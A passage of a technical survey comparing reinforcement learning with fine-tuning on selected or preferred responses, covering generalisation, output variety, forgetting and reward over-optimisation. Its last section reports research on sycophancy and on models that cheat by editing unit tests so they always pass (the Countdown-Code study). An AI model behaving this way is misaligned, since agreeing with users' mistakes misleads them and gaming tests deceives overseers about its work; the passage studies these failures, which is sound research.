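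In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples matter, using artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on a response's length. In one task, the shortest responses were best, and the reference model rarely wrote them. PPO learned this task faster when it sampled small batches often than when it trained on large batches that went out of date. In another task, responses of average length were best, and the age of the samples made little difference.

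Training on rejected responses followed the same pattern. DPO clearly beat SFT on preferred responses when the best responses were unusually short, but the two performed about equally when the best responses were of typical length. So both features help most when good responses are unlikely under the reference model. Chaudhry's results on number puzzles are consistent with this, since most of GRPO's improvement on the harder training sets came from problems the starting model rarely solved.

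On the AlpacaFarm data, fresher samples also improved a form of repeated SFT that gives more weight to responses with higher rewards. Tajwar and colleagues prove that such methods, when they sample from the current model, tend to concentrate on a few good responses, as reinforcement learning does.

Reusing samples too often is more of a problem for repeated selection than for PPO. In the task that rewarded short responses, training twice on each selected response was more efficient than training once, but training on it many times slowed learning. PPO worked well with eight updates per sample, probably because clipping limits the influence of old samples.

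Fresh samples and rejected responses also help in different ways. When the best responses were unusually short, DPO on fresh pairs did better than offline DPO, PPO or repeated SFT. Repeated selection can therefore benefit from fresh samples but still miss some of what rejected responses add. That may partly explain why three rounds of selection recovered only about 30% of GRPO's lead in Chaudhry's experiment, though three rounds may simply have been too few.

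### When the model almost never writes a good response

If good responses are rare enough, even a large sample won't contain one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse this problem for a model that judges its own responses. They call the training sharpening because it concentrates probability on the responses the model already rates highly, so the model no longer needs to generate many and choose among them.

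An SFT-based method is provably minimax optimal, meaning that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case, if the initial model has sufficient coverage, meaning that it already gives good responses enough probability. Without that coverage, a method based on RLHF can do better by exploring, which means trying responses and learning from them during training.

Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will write a fully correct solution about once in ten billion attempts, so filtering complete answers is hopeless. If the score also rewards partial progress, the model can become reliable at the first step, then the second, and so on, with each stage taking only tens of attempts.

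Repeated selection could also make progress this way, because each round starts from a better model. It would still depend on what the model happens to sample, whereas an exploring algorithm can seek out unfamiliar responses. But ordinary PPO and GRPO also mostly sample from the current policy, so the theorem from Huang and colleagues shows what reinforcement learning can achieve with good exploration and doesn't imply that the usual algorithms achieve it. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, neither PPO nor expert iteration explored much.

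### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

It's not obvious why fresh samples should help when a reward model scores them. The reward model learned from the same human comparisons that DPO uses directly. Converting those comparisons into a score can lose information about what people want, but neither that step nor generating more responses can add any.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turn this puzzle into a theorem. Suppose that the available reward models are exactly the functions of the form

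$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is any policy the developers could train. They can then use the preference data in two ways:

- Direct training puts $\log \pi$ into the Bradley-Terry formula and chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ that makes the observed preferences as probable as possible.
- Reward-model training maximises the same quantity over the same functions, so it finds $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output then aims for the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again.

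Both routes produce the same policies, however much data there is. If a KL penalty replaces the bonus, the direct route becomes DPO, and the result still holds if the model can represent the best policies. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

This theorem does not show that SFT on preferred responses is equivalent to RLHF, because its direct route uses both responses in each pair. In a result closer to SFT, from the 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues consider a form of self-play in which the preferred response is always a demonstration and the rejected one is always a fresh sample from the model. With a linear loss, the average update is exactly that of SFT on the demonstrations, because the updates that lower the probability of the model's own samples, regardless of their quality, cancel out on average.

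The researchers then tested whether the two routes perform equally well in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with ones written by people. For offline DPO, they used the human preference pairs. For online DPO, a model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became the training pair. They kept the loss and settings the same, so only the training data differed.

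| Training | Win rate, Pythia 1.4B | Win rate, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (the starting model) | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO on the SFT model's summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO on the offline DPO model's summaries | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO was about six points better at both sizes, even with the same human data. But both versions use the DPO loss, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about SFT on preferred responses. The SFT row gives results for the model before any preference training.

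The online version of DPO resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It draws one set of samples from the starting model and uses a reward model to pick the best of 25. The main difference is that it also trains on the worst. The researchers did not run SFT on the best summaries alone, but they tested best-of-n sampling without training. With the 1.4B SFT model, the best of 25 stayed well below a 50% win rate. Even if one round of fine-tuning on the best samples worked perfectly, it would only match that result, so it would probably take several rounds to catch up with online DPO.

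### Testing the rival explanations

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers several other reasons for the gap. Stronger control of drift from the reference model can't explain it, because both versions used the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for online DPO raised the 1.4B model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help by making the optimum easier to find, even if they contain no new information about preferences.

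Another possible explanation is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied training data. To test this, the researchers replaced the human pairs with pairs written entirely by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, which should have shrunk the gap if variety explained it. Offline DPO now scored 56.8%, online DPO on the SFT model's summaries 58.8%, and online DPO on the offline DPO model's summaries 65.2%.

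The researchers emphasise the gap of more than eight points between the first and last of these figures. But the gap between offline and online DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0 once both used the SFT model's summaries. This suggests that much of the original gap came from who wrote the training responses, which supports the explanation based on fresh samples. The comparison is inexact because the labeller also changed.

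The reward model predicted preferences better than a policy trained on the same data. On held-out comparisons, the 1.4B reward model gave the observed preference an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for a policy trained directly on the pairs and 0.526 for DPO. Higher likelihoods went with better best-of-n results. This helps to explain online DPO's lead, but it does not explain why a reward model would learn more from the same comparisons.

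One proposed explanation is the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognising a good response is often simpler than producing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. If the rule behind people's preferences is simple, a reward model can learn it from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all possible policies.

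Some evidence supports this. In best-of-n tests, a small reward model worked nearly as well as a large one, while a larger policy helped a lot, which suggests that judging summaries takes a less complex model than writing them. The idea also predicts that online DPO should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, and the researchers tried two such tasks:

- For summaries of only two words, writing is hardly more complex than judging. Online DPO scored 23.2% and offline DPO 21.9%.
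- When the score measured word overlap with a hidden reference summary, a perfect judge would have to know that summary, and could then simply write it out. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. With a hidden reference, the reward model may have been inaccurate, which would have given online training little useful feedback.

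If the explanation is right, fine-tuning on selected responses can bring the same benefit, as long as a reward model selects them. RAFT, SuperHF and AlpacaFarm's expert iteration all use a reward model this way, while SFT on the responses people preferred does not. This may be one reason those three methods did better than SFT on the winners of single human comparisons.

However, the generation-verification gap can't explain GRPO's lead over selection on mathematics problems. Both methods get their scores there from the same ready-made verifier, so neither has to learn one.

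## How do the methods differ in generalisation, variety and forgetting?

Two models with the same score on their training task can differ in how they handle unfamiliar prompts, how varied their responses are and how many earlier skills they keep. Researchers often report that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT and keeps more earlier skills, but produces less varied responses. However, most of them trained their SFT models on answers from people or from another model, so their results are about imitation in general and don't directly test fine-tuning on a model's own selected responses.

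### Performance on unfamiliar prompts

Researchers often measure generalisation by the generalisation gap. This is a model's score on new prompts from the same source as its training prompts, minus its score on prompts from a different source. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a model performs well, since a model that scores equally badly on both has a gap of zero.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, best-of-16 and PPO on LLaMA 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. In one experiment, the researchers trained the models to summarise Reddit posts, using human-written summaries for SFT, and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by PPO and then SFT, and all three got worse on news by a similar amount. The reward model generalised well, predicting 75.8% of human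 preferences about Reddit summaries and 71.6% about news summaries.

The other experiment used the models from AlpacaFarm, whose SFT data were answers by text-davinci-003. This time PPO beat best-of-16, and SFT again came last. The three methods had similar generalisation gaps on a varied set of public instructions, but PPO had a much smaller gap than SFT on instructions with several steps that build on each other. Across both experiments, PPO always scored higher than SFT, but its gap was clearly smaller in only one of three tests. Neither experiment trained a model on the responses that best-of-16 picked.

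A starker contrast comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed a rule:

- In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.
- In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training, and had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

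The SFT data were expert solutions, not the model's own samples. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of compute. The table shows success rates for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation, both measured under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting model | After PPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
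| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Accuracy probably fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because the model kept giving compass directions, the only kind in its training data, and not because it forgot how to navigate. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the verifier's comments on them, and the model still did badly under the new rule. They conclude that the problem lies in SFT itself, but a fairer test of fine-tuning on selected responses would use the starting model's own correct answers.

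Unlike the main SFT models, PPO also trained on several attempts per problem, with feedback after each. On the text card game under the new rule, PPO's gain rose from 0.5 points with one attempt to 6.0 points with ten, using the same computing budget.

### Is the advantage a matter of which examples the model learns from?

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that GRPO generalises better because it ignores some of the data. They had the starting model attempt each training example eight times, and classed the example as easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. GRPO learns nothing from easy or hard examples because their answers all get the same reward, while SFT learns from every example.

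They tested this on Qwen models that take images as input, using the datasets' correct labels as SFT data. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on hard examples raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.3% to 85.3%, but lowered its accuracy on artistic pictures of the same objects from 57.3% to 43.3%. Medium examples gave 85.5% and 58.7%. In longer runs on the full dataset, removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to overtake GRPO on unfamiliar images:

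| Training of the 7B model | Ordinary photographs | Average of four unfamiliar test sets |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 93.7 | 57.6 |
| GRPO on everything | 90.8 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 92.2 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 91.4 | 61.1 |

(The paper gives the last average as 62.1, but the four scores it lists average 61.1.) The methods ranked in the same order on the unfamiliar sets with the 3-billion-parameter model, but the differences were smaller.

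Hard examples produce larger updates, so a few of them can have a big effect. When they made up 5% of the data, accuracy on the artistic pictures fell by 3.7 points. DFT limits a similar effect through the loss, by shrinking the updates from tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers applies much of this filter automatically, since it skips problems with no correct attempt. On this account, selection should generalise about as well as GRPO. An experiment by Lu and colleagues allows a check. They trained two models to reason about problems with images and tested them on five benchmarks outside the training dataset. The smaller model averaged 48.7 after SFT on its own correct answers and 49.3 after GRPO, while the larger model averaged 54.2 after SFT and 53.9 after GRPO. SFT on medium-difficulty problems with answers by GLM-4.5, a stronger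 model, did better than either method, averaging 51.5 for the smaller model and 56.2 for the larger.

*Is it RL or Data?* found a less favourable result for selection on number puzzles, again using the model's own correct answers as SFT data. The unfamiliar puzzles had more steps and wider ranges of numbers. GRPO led one round of selection by only 3.0 points on them, but about a third of GRPO's answers hit the length limit. With twice the limit, GRPO led by 11.5 points, compared with 15 points on familiar puzzles. So GRPO was better at the task in general, but its advantage didn't grow on unfamiliar puzzles.

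Chaudhry also tested these models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The starting model scored 88.0%, the selection models about 91% to 92%, and the GRPO models about 93%. A control model rewarded only for stating a final answer, right or wrong, scored 93.2%, so an improvement on a new task can come entirely from better formatting.

### Variety within and across prompts

Variety matters for tasks such as writing stories, and also for training, because selection works only if the samples differ. Kirk and colleagues measured it in two ways. Let $D$ be any score for how varied a set of texts is, and let $y_{i,j}$ be the model's $j$th response to prompt $i$. With $N$ prompts and $K$ responses to each,

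$$\text{variety within prompts} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}\big), \qquad \text{variety across prompts} = D\big(\{y_{1,1},\dots,y_{N,1}\}\big)$$

They used 500 prompts and 16 responses to each. A model that writes the same good summary of a post every time has low variety within prompts. If it also uses one template for every post, it has low variety across prompts. For $D$, they used three scores:

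- **Wording.** This score counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" together have six words, of which four are distinct.
- **Meaning.** A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the score is one minus the average similarity between vectors.
- **Logic.** Another model judges whether sentences from different responses contradict or imply each other. More contradictions mean more variety.

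On the Reddit summaries, PPO's outputs for the same prompt varied much less in wording and meaning than those of SFT on human-written summaries. The difference across prompts was smaller. The logic score hardly differed between the two methods. Best-of-16, which also uses a reward model, roughly matched or exceeded SFT's variety of wording and meaning across prompts, so using a reward model doesn't by itself explain PPO's lower variety.

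In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty further reduced the variety of PPO's responses to the same prompt, as well as their quality, although in theory it should keep PPO closer to the more varied SFT model. This counts against the suggestion, from the discussion of text-davinci-002's mode collapse, that the penalty protects variety. The researchers saw no meaningful differences in variety between the AlpacaFarm models, perhaps because these variety scores suit short texts.

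### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

For problems with a checkable answer, pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds) measures a more useful kind of variety. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and use the estimate

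$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ of those samples, picked at random, are all wrong. The result is then averaged over problems.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@$k$ for large $k$. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to about 48%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 128 attempts.

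Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

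Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. Of 25 such GSM8K problems that the starting model solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same trend. Raising the sampling temperature of the trained models to restore their entropy helped a little but didn't close the gap.

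In contrast, Yue and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, raised pass@k above the starting model's at every $k$ they tested. The data again came from another model, so the result doesn't suggest that training a model on a selection of its own answers would widen the range of problems it can solve.

*Is it RL or Data?* tested selection directly. The ranges cover models trained on different sets of puzzles.

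| Model | Average accuracy of one sampled attempt | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.5 | 80.3 | 98.0 |
| One round of selection | 51.2 to 54.4 | 83.0 to 84.9 | 94.0 to 96.3 |
| Three rounds of selection | 58.5 | 85.6 | 96.7 |
| GRPO | 70.1 to 77.1 | 87.4 to 92.7 | 95.7 to 96.7 |

Neither method solved more problems than the starting model at 64 attempts. The pass@k columns cover only 100 problems, so the small falls could be chance. Both methods made the model more reliable, GRPO much more so. Selection sometimes reduces coverage more, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on MATH, where learning only from correct answers lowered pass@256 more than GRPO did.

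These results come from particular training recipes and do not establish a fixed limit. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment could produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems, can already extend a model beyond its original abilities. It is also a large practical gain when a model learns to reliably produce a solution it used to find once in a thousand attempts, especially if no verifier is available to pick out the correct attempt.

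### How repeated selection narrows the outputs

Ranking by score narrows a model's outputs by design. In the earlier example, the four responses have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so two samples from the reference model differ 70% of the time. After one perfect round of best-of-4 they differ 66% of the time, after two rounds 30%, and after three rounds 0.2%, because the top response then has almost all the probability. Repeated selection usually has no KL penalty to limit this concentration, so developers have to choose when to stop.

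With a pass-or-fail verifier, the narrowing comes from chance, because each round has few samples. Suppose every response is correct, each round keeps $m$ random samples for a prompt, and the model learns to reproduce exactly those. If $H_0$ is the chance that two samples differ at the start, the expected chance after $t$ rounds is

$$H_t = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^t$$

After ten rounds, about 6% of the original variety remains with four samples per round, and 52% with 16. Population geneticists use the same formula for the loss of genetic variation in small populations. Real models lose variety more slowly, since they don't memorise each batch perfectly and are rarely trained on the same prompt in every round. Reinforcement learning also works from small samples, so it can drift in the same way.

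### Loss of earlier skills

Training a model on a new task often worsens its performance on old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They usually measure it as the drop in scores on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Comparing training methods this way is fair only if the models have learned the new task equally well, because a model that has barely changed in training will forget little whichever method is used.

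Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used SFT or GRPO to train dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested them on six general benchmarks. The SFT data were mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o, both checked for correct final answers, and tool-use examples from an existing dataset. GRPO had no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier skills, while the SFT models lost a lot, most of all in mathematics.

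The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from the original model $\pi_0$ on the new task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction to the RLHF penalty, so it grows large when the new model stops giving responses that the original often gave. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small test network. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained at most 58%.

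The experiment with the small network shows why the choice of SFT data matters. Given a picture of an even digit, the network had to name any even digit, and given an odd one, any odd digit. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, and the original network spread its guesses among them. In one version of the SFT data, the answer for every even digit was 0. The network had to abandon the other four correct answers for no benefit, and it forgot more of an earlier task, recognising clothes. When the researchers instead chose correct labels as close as possible to the original network's guesses, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

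Shenfeld and colleagues then separated the two features that distinguish GRPO from SFT, using the chemistry questions.

| | Answers from the current model | Stored answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong answers | GRPO: little forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |
| Correct answers only | SFT on fresh correct answers: little forgetting | Ordinary SFT: more forgetting |

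Fine-tuning on selected responses with new samples at every step (the lower left cell) behaved much like GRPO. Fresh samples, discussed earlier as a source of higher scores, therefore also seem to protect old skills, whether or not the method trains on wrong answers.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Among distributions that always give a correct answer, the closest to the current model, measured by $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$, is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Shenfeld and colleagues use this to argue that reinforcement learning ends at the closest successful policy even without a KL penalty. But their proof assumes that each update perfectly fits the filtered samples, which describes an idealised round of selection and SFT better than an ordinary policy-gradient step. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, one policy-gradient step raised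 B's logit three times as much as C's, although both were correct. Small steps can therefore move the model towards whichever correct answer was already more likely.

Training on samples from the starting model does not by itself prevent forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports severe forgetting after SFT on responses that the starting model wrote before training. Drawing new samples at the start of each pass over the prompts reduced forgetting, as did SFT on responses saved from a reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning still caused the least forgetting. The severe forgetting probably occurs because repeated passes over a fixed set make the model fit the exact wording of those samples, which moves it further from its original distribution than the filter requires.

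Later work partly disputes the role of KL divergence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on science questions and found that drift in the outputs did not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular computations, but it learned the new task more slowly.

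*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a more specific explanation for forgetting. In a simple mathematical model of classification, SFT on correct demonstrations also fits their style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness does not favour any particular style. The proof covers one-token answers and exact gradients, so it may not carry over to long responses. If the result does carry over, training on a model's own samples should cause less forgetting than training on demonstrations from other sources, because the samples are already in the model's style.

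Developers who have to use answers from people or another model can limit the drift directly. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) trains the model towards an intermediate target that moves as training proceeds, which bounds the KL divergence at each stage.

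## Which method is safer when the feedback is wrong?

A model can lose variety and old skills even when its training score is accurate, and real scores also contain mistakes. Reward models overrate some responses, code tests have loopholes, and people approve of answers they would reject if they knew more. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on preferred responses both push a model towards whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. The second method might pick up fewer of these mistakes, or it might only pick them up more slowly because it is weaker.

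### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with people takes a huge number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. The researchers treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

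With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ reflects how fast the reward rises at first, and $b$ reflects how fast errors offset that rise. Both constants differ between the methods, and $b$ gets smaller as the proxy reward model gets larger. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

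| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Drift $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

The best-of-n formula, which Gao and colleagues chose after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, also held on new data at $n = 60{,}000$.

PPO had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or over-optimisation. But a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, so this doesn't make PPO safer at a given KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. When they compared the two at equal proxy reward, the gold reward curves looked much more alike. PPO's gold reward was lower at first but reached a higher peak.

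A KL penalty did not help in these experiments. With it, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at the same drift but no higher gold reward, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. If this result holds more widely, the number of rounds matters more than the lack of a penalty in most selection methods (SuperHF has one).

Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward still rises, only more slowly. For it to fall, the proxy has to be wrong more systematically about unusual responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep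 rewarding extra length long after it stops helping.

Better feedback raises the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing, and above that more data helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given amount of data can justify. In their model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and no method can gain more than

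$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the second term, further drift can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise that term by about 2.3, which is also what a tenfold increase in $n$ adds to the KL divergence of best-of-n.

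Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each test prompt, they sampled 8,192 responses and either applied best-of-n or reweighted the sample according to the RLHF optimum. With more data, the peak gold reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ for both targets, and the fit was almost equally good (for the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation with best-of-n and 99.1% with the RLHF optimum). But they trained no policy, so their results would not show any extra risk from PPO itself.

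Leaving out the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods over-optimise, and that the reinforcement learning formula above fits their win rates.

### Why expert iteration did not decline in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with real crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm. PPO's win rate had fallen from its peak by step 200, and best-of-n did worse with 128 samples than with 16. But when they used expert iteration, training models on the best of 4, 16 or 128 responses, the win rate levelled off and did not fall.

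Expert iteration may not be safer just because it avoided the decline. Dubois and colleagues suggest that it may simply have been bad at optimising the reward. Their other results support this, since expert iteration fell well short of best-of-n. A model that had learned to imitate best-of-128 perfectly would have declined along with it. More rounds would probably have brought expert iteration closer to declining.

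Over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm also depended heavily on noise in the feedback, and most of it came from training labels that the researchers had flipped at random. PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration all kept improving when the researchers replaced the noisy simulated feedback with that of a single, consistent GPT-4 judge. Best-of-1024 was then much better than PPO, whereas PPO did better with human feedback.

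Poor feedback can cancel the benefit of training. In human evaluation, the starting model had a win rate of 44%. After PPO training, the win rate was 43% with the noisy simulated feedback, 50% with the consistent GPT-4 feedback, and 55% with human feedback.

### Is selection safer or only weaker?

A fair test would compare the two methods at the same drift or the same proxy reward, and check both against a trusted judge. Gao and colleagues did this for best-of-n, but they did not fine-tune a model on the responses it picked. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models by selection and found that RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO at equal drift. However, they measured reward with the same reward model used in training, which can't reveal over-optimisation.

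In theory, selection has a clear advantage against one kind of error, where the reward model gives a bad output an extremely high score. In the comments on Buck Shlegeris's 2022 forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, a user called LawrenceC imagines a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, plus one bad sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. If all the sentences are equally likely and a filter keeps everything above 99, about 10,000 sentences pass, and the bad one comes up about once in 10,000 draws from those that pass.

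The RLHF optimum handles this badly because it multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Keeping the bad sentence below half of all outputs requires a $\beta$ above about 7,200. A penalty that strong raises the probability of the best normal sentence relative to the worst by only 1.4%, so the model learns nothing useful.

RLHF can gain this advantage too, since capping the reward at 100 fixes the problem. Fine-tuning can easily lose it if developers select responses by rank and repeat the process. Five perfect rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to best-of-n with about a million samples, and the model would then write the bad sentence 65% of the time. A fixed pass mark is safer because every response passes after one perfect round, so further rounds change nothing.

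Developers can also make the reward model less likely to overrate responses. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model to give the responses that best-of-n selected using it low scores relative to ordinary responses, while still predicting the human preferences in the data. This lowers the score of a response that looks good only because of the reward model's mistakes, but not of one that the preference data clearly support. On summaries of Reddit posts, this reward model raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

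Xu and colleagues then ran PPO against the cautious reward model with no KL penalty. The policy drifted far, but its summaries were generally as good as or better than those from DPO and other leading methods. Large drift is therefore not a reliable sign of over-optimisation, and comparing methods at equal drift can be unfair to one that improves by drifting further.

Shlegeris argues that if RLHF gets more out of a model than careful prompting does, developers can reach the performance they need with a less capable model, which is probably safer. The same reasoning would count against fine-tuning on preferred responses wherever it gets less out of the same model than RLHF does. This assumes that developers stop once the performance is good enough, but commercial developers usually want as much as they can get.

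### Errors that survive the filter

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Suppose a user makes a mistake, and the model agrees with it half the time and corrects it half the time. If raters approve of 80% of the agreeing answers but only 40% of the corrections, 67% of the approved answers agree with the mistake. A model trained perfectly on the approved answers will agree with it just as often. Repeating the procedure raises this to 80% and then 89%.

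RLHF has the same problem. If the reward is the approval rate and $\beta$ is 0.1, the RLHF optimum agrees with the mistake 98% of the time. One round of selection does much less damage, but it also does less to encourage good behaviour that raters correctly approve. Shlegeris says that mistaken feedback in RLHF actively selects for a model that deceives people, and the same is true of fine-tuning on preferred responses.

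Automatic checks can let cheating through as well. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle as two program files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing the test so that it always passed. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed, and about 1.2% of those were cheats.

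After SFT on this data, other models hardly ever cheated. But when the researchers continued training with GRPO, using the same flawed test as the reward, several models began cheating within 100 steps. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, cheated 80% to 90% of the time during training and over 96% of the time in the final evaluation. The SFT data seems to have caused this, because only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight to GRPO. The type of cheating also matched the data: a model that had seen the examples rewrote the test, while one that learned to cheat without them changed the puzzle's target number.

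Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, with or without the contaminated data. In another test with 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues found that three smaller models started cheating sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were.

A single round of fine-tuning on filtered data looked safe when tested, but it left a tendency to cheat that reinforcement learning could bring out. Repeated selection might bring it out too, especially on hard problems. If a model solves a problem honestly 0.1% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, about 91% of the solutions that pass are cheats. In this experiment, o4-mini tended to cheat when it couldn't find a real solution, which is when there are the fewest honest solutions to select.

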